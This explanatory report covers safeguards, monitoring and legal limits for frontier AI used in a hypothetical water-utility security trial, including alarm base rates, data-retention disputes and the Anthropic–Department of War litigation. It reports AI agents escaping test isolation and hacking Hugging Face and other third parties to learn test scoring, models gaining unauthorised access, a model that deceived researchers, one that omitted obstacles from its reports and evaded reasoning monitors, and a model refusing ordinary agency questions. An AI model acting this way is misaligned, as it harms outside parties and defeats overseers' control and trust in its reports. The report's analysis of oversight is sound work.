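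For breaches that do need judgement, the only offence Anthropic names as grounds for removal is serving customers through the programme without separate approval. For other breaches, such as a careless scan, a participant can't easily predict whether it will get a phone call or lose its access. The workable clause for the water trial is more definite because it requires suspension on the same day, followed by a decision from the safety officer. The officer might restore access with a warning after an honest mistake, such as testing a machine whose owner's permission had just expired, but end access for a utility that attacked its neighbour.

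### Why most alarms are false

Suspending a utility every time a detector raised an alarm would be a mistake. Suppose the 30 utilities run 10,000 sessions in twelve weeks, 10 of them forbidden, and a detector catches 90% of the forbidden sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 9 forbidden sessions, miss one, and raise about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,990). Automatic suspension would therefore interrupt about 100 permitted sessions to stop 9 forbidden ones.

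When forbidden use is rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of harmless sessions can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

One person can sort through 109 alarms in about 27 hours over the whole trial, at 15 minutes each. A public service with 10 million sessions and the same rates would raise about 109,000 alarms, which would take more than 27,000 hours to review.

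A small group of verified users helps in another way too. The developer can give the detector each utility's signed list of machines, so it doesn't flag an attack on a listed test controller. Better vetting, however, has an odd effect:

| Situation | Forbidden sessions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
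| Better vetting | 1 | 0.9 on average | about 100 | 1% |
| Detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| Both improvements | 1 | 0.9 on average | about 10 | 8% |

Better vetting makes the trial safer, but it also means that any given alarm is less likely to be real. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Organisers who vet participants carefully should therefore also make false alarms easier to identify, for example by letting reviewers phone the engineer involved to ask what she was doing.

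Reviewers can also learn a lot from repeated alarms. If false alarms were random, an honest engineer who runs 30 sessions would have about a 1 in 300 chance of setting off three or more. In practice they won't be random, because someone whose job is to write exploits will look suspicious every day. Reviewers can compare an engineer's sessions only if someone has kept records of them.

### The dispute over records

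Many of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention", under which the company discarded their prompts and the model's answers after analysing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company will keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models.

Anthropic argued that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a refused request, hoping one would work, or spread an extortion campaign over several weeks. Misuse of a stolen login can be hard to spot for the same reason, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), because each of the thief's requests can look ordinary on its own.

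Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see non-public information, privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. If Anthropic stored such data, these firms would have to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules. They were less worried about review than about who would do it. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic had not argued that detection required exactly 30 days.

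Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's earlier admission that its data retention rule would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced its own version of zero data retention, as Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* recounts. Anthropic had cited the same collective action problem when it dropped its pledge to pause.

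Less than a month later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* repeated that checking each interaction separately and discarding it immediately was "not sufficient". But the company gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready on 23 November. For twelve weeks, some customers could therefore use these models under the arrangement that Anthropic had just called inadequate. It may have judged these established companies to be low-risk, and it also had a strong commercial reason to do so.

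### What Anthropic can no longer see

Under the new system, customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they may store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm and the IDs of the conversations involved. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team then reviews those conversations and reports back to Anthropic. A team might plan to respond within seven calendar days.

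Anthropic also gets an alert, but its staff can't open the conversations. They know that the software flagged, say, a possible attempt to build a hacking tool, and they know how the customer replied, but they can't check whether the reply is true. If the system's alerts are about as accurate as those in the water trial, an honest customer will report a false alarm about eleven times out of twelve, so a dishonest report of one will be hard to spot.

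How much this matters depends on who broke the limit. If a thief has stolen an engineer's login, the utility wants to catch the thief as much as the developer does. The utility's staff may be better reviewers, because they know which tests their managers approved. But if a manager told the engineer to probe a neighbouring utility, the people who investigate the alarm may work for that manager. The delay is also a problem for the water trial, whose clause provides for suspension on the day of a breach. A customer that took seven days to respond could leave a thief with a week's access, unless the developer acted on the alert alone.

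The system also doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or session data from Claude Managed Agents, so a utility that used such agents would need another way to monitor them. Anthropic hasn't published how long a period the software examines at once, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that the stored safety records are in a protected format that even the customer's own staff can't read directly. Organisers should make sure before a trial that reviewers have another way to read flagged conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic doesn't use the data to train its classifiers. This makes it harder for the company to learn from false alarms than if it had the text.

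On some cloud platforms, the cloud provider rather than Anthropic operates the safeguards. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS*, written before the launch, noted that nobody could yet judge how well the system would detect abuse or avoid false positives. Until someone publishes figures on both, customers can't tell whether their alarms will be closer to the first row of the table or the third.

The argument for the compromise is that a bank that can't legally share its records would otherwise not use the model, or would use a competitor's with less monitoring. This is a good argument for ordinary users, but a weaker one for participants who get reduced blocking. An organisation with an exemption from data retention for Mythos or Fable models may also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for its internal work. A red team could then work with almost no technical blocks and no stored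 conversations. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results under zero-retention agreements, so it might know that a classifier had flagged a conversation but be unable to read it.

OpenAI may eventually see still less, because it has begun early tests of a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them.

A developer may have no way to detect a breach when its model runs on a classified government network. The computers may be cut off from the outside, and secrecy rules determine who may read the logs. Unless the contract says otherwise, the developer may receive no prompts, alerts or classifier results. The government is then the user, the record keeper and the only reviewer. The developer has to rely on whatever limits it built into the model beforehand, and on officials who may have ordered the prohibited use.

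### When the model breaks the limit

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended. This became an urgent problem in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible. METR examined the agents' behaviour and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It thought they were mostly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

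Hugging Face was the main outside victim, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also reached other third parties. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test, and vetting users would not have protected them, because no user had asked for the attack.

OpenAI was slow to notice. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. According to CyberScoop, the report concluded that the agents' behaviour had emerged more than two months before the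 breach, and that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security. The models were pursuing their tasks in ways that OpenAI didn't want, so better containment of the test would not have solved the whole problem.

OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The choice was reasonable in that many of the key events happened that week, but it left the earlier warning signs to OpenAI's own account. An outsider's view of why staff missed those signs might have been more useful to other developers than another description of the attack.

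Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. It reported three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests. It planned an independent review with METR. Since a company that regularly runs such tests can take up to three months to report a breach, 30 water utilities probably shouldn't count on noticing one quickly.

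Both companies then halted some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures were substantial, but the companies took them after outsiders had already suffered a break-in.

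### Did stopping rules exist beforehand?

In its next case, OpenAI stopped earlier, before the model was released. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a successor to Astra that would handle more work without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI called off the release in late September.

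It is unclear whether OpenAI was following a rule it had written in advance. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards, which suggests that OpenAI had some standard to judge it by. But the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework measure a model's capabilities, so a model could stay below both and still be too disobedient to release. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it acted without permission.

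OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safety document Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra comfortably passed the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, or whether OpenAI weighed the same kind of evidence differently the second time.

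Other companies' policies are similarly open-ended. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them, so outsiders can assess less before a danger appears. Seven of the twelve companies they rated scored zero for involving internal auditors. Someone who read such a policy in June could hardly have predicted which event in July would lead to a halt, or how long it would last.

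A stopping rule can be specific without predicting the reason for a breach. A fair argument for this vagueness is that a rule written in spring might have named the wrong events, since few people would have guessed then that hundreds of agents would attack another company to learn how a test was scored. But OpenAI's models had been breaking out of their test environments for weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and a rule that halted testing at the first escape would have applied whatever the agents were trying to do. It would have been valuable for the signs that somebody saw and did not act on, though not for those that OpenAI missed.

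The workable clause for the water trial needs a rule of this kind. At present, if the model breaks a limit, the developer suspends only the utility where it happened. That makes sense when an engineer is at fault. But all 30 utilities use the same model, so whatever it did at one plant it might do at the other 29. The organisers could add:

If the model tries to enter a machine outside the signed lists and no engineer told it to, the developer suspends the model at all 30 utilities the same day, even if it did no damage. The developer informs the machine's owner within 24 hours. The trial resumes only after the safety officer accepts, in writing, an explanation of what happened and a change that makes a repeat unlikely.

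The safety officer decides when to resume and shouldn't work for the developer, because a developer's employee would have the same reasons to continue as everyone else. Some of these halts will turn out to be unnecessary, for example because the model mistyped an address. The utilities would then miss a few days of scans, which they could run the following week.

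## Can a developer hold a government customer to its limits?

A developer may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, so its limits depend on the customer honouring a contract. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, demanded that Anthropic give up two such limits. Anthropic refused, and the government banned its products. By late November one court had struck down the ban, while another had upheld a narrower exclusion. Neither ruling obliges the Department to respect Anthropic's limits.

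A developer can refuse to supply a government on terms it dislikes, but it has no reliable way to make the government accept the developer's terms. It may also lose far more than one contract by refusing.

### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after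 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Department platform, GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the Department use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed officials to put such a clause in every Department contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted Department-wide policy.

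Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that better models and tests could resolve. His main argument on surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, which improving Claude would not change.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might declare its services essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide them without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience"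 agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

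### The agreement that OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract over.

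But the published contract also lets the Department use the model for "all lawful purposes". It mostly reconciles the red lines with that permission by stating them as duties the Department already has. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human ...". Any handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several named surveillance laws.

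After criticism, OpenAI and the Department added a more direct limit on 2 March. It prohibits intentionally using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI operates the safeguards, can update its classifiers, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It argued that competitors had weakened their safeguards for national security customers and depended mainly on usage policies.

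The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, because the company could not see the Department's prompts or enforce its policy technically. Claude Gov had software that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks why the Department accepted from OpenAI what it had rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that might be legal, while OpenAI's original text forbade very little that the law and the Department's own policies didn't already forbid.

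### If the law or the policy changed

A limit that refers to the law may weaken if the law changes. OpenAI says its contract explicitly refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, and that later changes therefore won't loosen the limits.

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim that the contract freezes these rules. It cites the Department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date and depends on whatever law, regulation or Department policy "requires". If the Department stopped requiring human control, this limit would, on a natural reading, disappear too. The surveillance clause names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both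 since. An unpublished clause may freeze all these rules. Without one, a court might well read "applicable law" as the law that applies on the day of use.

The March amendment is stronger because it names a forbidden activity. But it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal.

| What changes | Anthropic's two exceptions | "Any lawful use" alone | OpenAI's agreement |
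|---|---|---|---|
| Congress permits more surveillance of Americans | Still bind | Permits the new surveillance | The March ban probably still binds; the rest depends on whether the contract freezes the law |
| The Department stops requiring human control of weapons | Still bind | Permits autonomous weapons if no other law forbids them | The written limit may lapse; the model still can't run on board a weapon |
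| Government lawyers secretly adopt a looser reading of the law | Still bind, though the parties may dispute what "mass surveillance" means | Permits whatever the lawyers now consider legal | OpenAI may notice the new use but not know the legal reasoning |
| An official knowingly breaks the limit | Anthropic probably never finds out | The developer may never find out | OpenAI has some chance of finding out, and can end the contract |

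Anthropic's wording would still apply after more changes in the law, but OpenAI has a better chance of knowing whether anyone obeys its limits. A developer could combine the two approaches by naming the forbidden use without mentioning the law and keeping its own monitoring. The Department rejected Anthropic's wording, so it would presumably reject the combination too.

The cloud-only rule is OpenAI's most durable protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the law. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. A drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in the cloud, but a cloud model could still choose targets for a person to approve in a few seconds. Laperruque points to Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it generated.

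A contract gives a developer little protection against a government prepared to use its other powers. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits, and officials can also apply pressure outside procurement, as they did with the export-control order of June 2026. OpenAI names termination as its remedy if the Department breaks their agreement. Termination would end OpenAI's part in the misuse, but the Department could continue with another supplier.

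### Surveillance that the government considers legal

Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that a promise to obey surveillance law protects Americans very much. The government collected phone records nationwide for a decade under one of the laws that OpenAI's contract cites. The government has also never published its legal argument for buying location data without a warrant, and no independent court has ruled on the question. A developer that promises to follow the law may therefore be agreeing to an interpretation it has never seen.

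He also thinks the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the March amendment could undo much of its value. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, but the military could say it hadn't been looking for them. The government may also argue that searching data it already has isn't "surveillance," because it has long applied that word only to collection.

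The exclusion of intelligence agencies seems more useful to him, because those agencies run many of the programmes he is worried about. But he asks whether an NSA analyst could get around it by joining a mixed task force or asking a colleague elsewhere in the Department to run the search. He also asks whether OpenAI regards the exclusion as permanent.

OpenAI had published its answers before his article appeared. It said that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, that the contract makes this explicit, and that OpenAI's safeguards and staff would provide further protection. It also said it was "confident that this cannot happen", which seems too confident. A classifier could flag a request to reconstruct one person's movements from phone data, but it couldn't determine whether the person was American or whether a secret legal opinion permitted the search. OpenAI's cleared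 engineers could ask, which is a real advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, but they might not get an answer.

### The California court: punishment for speaking

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two statutes. Judge Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Anthropic's central claim was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment prohibits. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

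Lin found unusually direct evidence of motive. When Hegseth announced the ban, he accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the formal designation was a four-page memo by Michael, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The government's records contained no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

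The government replied that it would have made the same assessment because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had said nothing. Lin disagreed, because the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos.

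The government had also failed to support its technical case for the ban. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, and the Department tests each new version before using it.

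Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban, and that the statute didn't cover the case. The statute concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system. It allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier from such systems, but not to order every military contractor to stop doing business with it.

This was a clear victory for Anthropic, but it didn't secure the company's two limits. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose another AI supplier. If Hegseth had simply ended the contract in February because Anthropic wouldn't accept his terms, the company would probably have had a much weaker case.

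### The D.C. Circuit: a risk without malice

Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (No. 26-1049), with Gregory Katsas writing the majority opinion and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

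The main legal dispute was about statutory wording. The California statute refers to an "adversary", while the one at issue here covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, the test is what Anthropic does to its model, regardless of its reasons.

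Anthropic had argued that the word should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Henderson agreed the statute requires malicious intent. The text can support either side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which favours the majority. But every developer "controls" its model by training it, so the majority's reading covers almost the whole industry.

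The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought the Department could reasonably fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle and lead to deaths. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's critical account, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that the majority cited Anthropic's ability to train and update the model and the company's stated concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy.

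These incidents look weaker as evidence in the California court's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive raised a question with a contractor. The record didn't show whether it was about ethics, law or Claude's abilities, and Amodei told the Department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

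The D.C. Circuit, however, applied a lenient standard. It asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. A refusal at a public health agency is poor evidence about a model adapted for the military, but it does show that a model's training can surprise a customer at an inconvenient time, which may be enough under such a standard. The majority also held that the Department's failure to follow the required procedure before the exclusion was harmless, because Anthropic's answers would not have changed the decision.

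The different statutes explain why the courts could disagree about what counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between that criticism and the exclusion, which it attributed to the refusal of a contract term. The courts judged somewhat different acts, since the California case included Trump's and Hegseth's public orders and the insults in them. But an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, notes that both cases rested on the same facts and record. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, at least for the public orders, because Hegseth and Trump largely stated their motives.

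The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. CCIA, an industry association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). OpenAI should perhaps be worried too, because it can update its classifiers while the Department is using its model, which gives it more control over a deployed system than Anthropic ever had. The Department currently accepts this, but a later secretary who fell out with OpenAI could cite that control as a risk.

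### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit will probably grant this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

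Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling in California. Its appeal against the March order there had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit decided.

For now, the California order blocks the wider ban, but the Department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. A company that builds software for the Department may have to remove Claude from that work, though it can generally keep using Claude for other customers. Steptoe noted that by mid-October the Department had not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

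### Who should have the last word?

The argument for an "any lawful use" clause is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI in a war but can't remove a chief executive such as Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, which published *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case. It argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong with officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The clause also lets an officer who uses several companies' models follow one set of rules instead of learning each company's exceptions.

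Anthropic replied that it had never tried to make military decisions or objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Department move to another supplier. A limit that both sides know in advance also differs from a veto, because the customer can work around it, just as an army can plan another route or buy another truck if the manufacturer says its vehicle can't cross deep water.

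But one of Anthropic's suggestions weakened this defence. Michael said in a court declaration that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to one of the limits, provided the Department phoned for authorisation in real time. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but for the Department it meant that a company executive might have to approve an operation already under way. In this case, a flat prohibition would have intruded less on military authority than one with exceptions granted by phone. Drafters who want exceptions for emergencies should write them into the contract beforehand.

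Even if a supplier is entitled to refuse certain uses, a single refusal achieves little because the customer can buy from another supplier. The limits would work if every capable supplier refused the same uses, and OpenAI says that several other developers share its red lines. But a few private companies would then in effect be deciding what an elected government's army may do, and this objection grows stronger as the limits become more effective.

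The government's argument is weakest where officials decide in secret what the law permits. Voters can't hold anyone accountable for a surveillance programme they don't know about, and courts can't correct a legal theory nobody has brought before them. In those cases a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles, though an unreliable one. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiations and kept only two, and a company with less money might have given up more.

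In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed the August ruling. EFF nonetheless thinks Congress should decide how the government may use AI for surveillance. Laperruque likewise wants public debate, rather than opaque contracts, to settle these questions. A statute would bind the Department whichever model it bought, and would remain in force even if a company changed its position or its management. Congress could also authorise uses that both companies now forbid, but it would have to do so in public.

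Legislation may take years, so the organisers of a pilot have to settle the matter themselves. If one of the 30 water utilities served an army base whose contracting officer insisted on "any lawful use", the signed list of machines would no longer be a firm limit, because the military can lawfully attack some computers without their owners' consent. The stopping rule would be just as awkward, because it lets the developer suspend the model at every utility on the same day, and Michael's memo warned about the power to shut off a model.

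In this trial the organisers have a good answer to the officer's objection, because the model only looks for flaws and the base would miss a few days of scans during a suspension. If the officer still objects, the organisers should exclude the base before the first scan, because removing it in week nine will be harder.

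## What may governments impose on a developer's trial?

A government can decide who may join a trial, or end it, even if it isn't taking part. In June 2026 the US government intervened in releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, each time restricting who could use the models without naming any forbidden purpose. The European Union mostly restricts uses instead. Its law lists forbidden practices, and separate rules make tests easier, but a company that follows those rules is still bound by the list.

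### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review scheme for new models. The order applies to "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests.

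A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The review therefore comes before a limited pilot as well as a general release. The developer also works with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, and Trump withdrew a draft in May partly because he thought the review was too long.

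The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. It also tells agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get access to AI security tools, so the water trial is close to what the administration wanted to encourage. The order doesn't prohibit partners from using a model in any particular way. It mentions limits on use only for the government's own early access, which must be subject to "appropriate" conditions. A developer could try to negotiate real limits as part of those conditions, although Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests it might have little success.

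Security practitioners doubted that a voluntary scheme would achieve much. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that such programmes work only when they create real accountability. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell thought the government wasn't equipped to oversee these models alone, and suggested a body funded by developers and backed by regulators. The lawyers writing on Mondaq worried instead that companies might find it hard to refuse, because refusing could attract national security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

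### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Ten days later, the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

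The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers behind it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

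Neither power fits very well. Users of Fable 5 receive answers to their requests, but never a copy of the model. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The bill would be unnecessary if the department could already control remote access. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians.

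The government's best reply is probably that access would transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak. Under the same regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program isn't an export, even though a patient engineer can work out the original code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before it ended.

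The restriction was also a poor way to separate harmful uses from harmless ones. In principle, an American planning to steal from a bank's customers could still use Fable 5, while a Canadian repairing her employer's server could not. Export law controls what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, so a department that relies on it will tend to restrict people by nationality even if its concern is what they might do.

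### What the evidence for the order was

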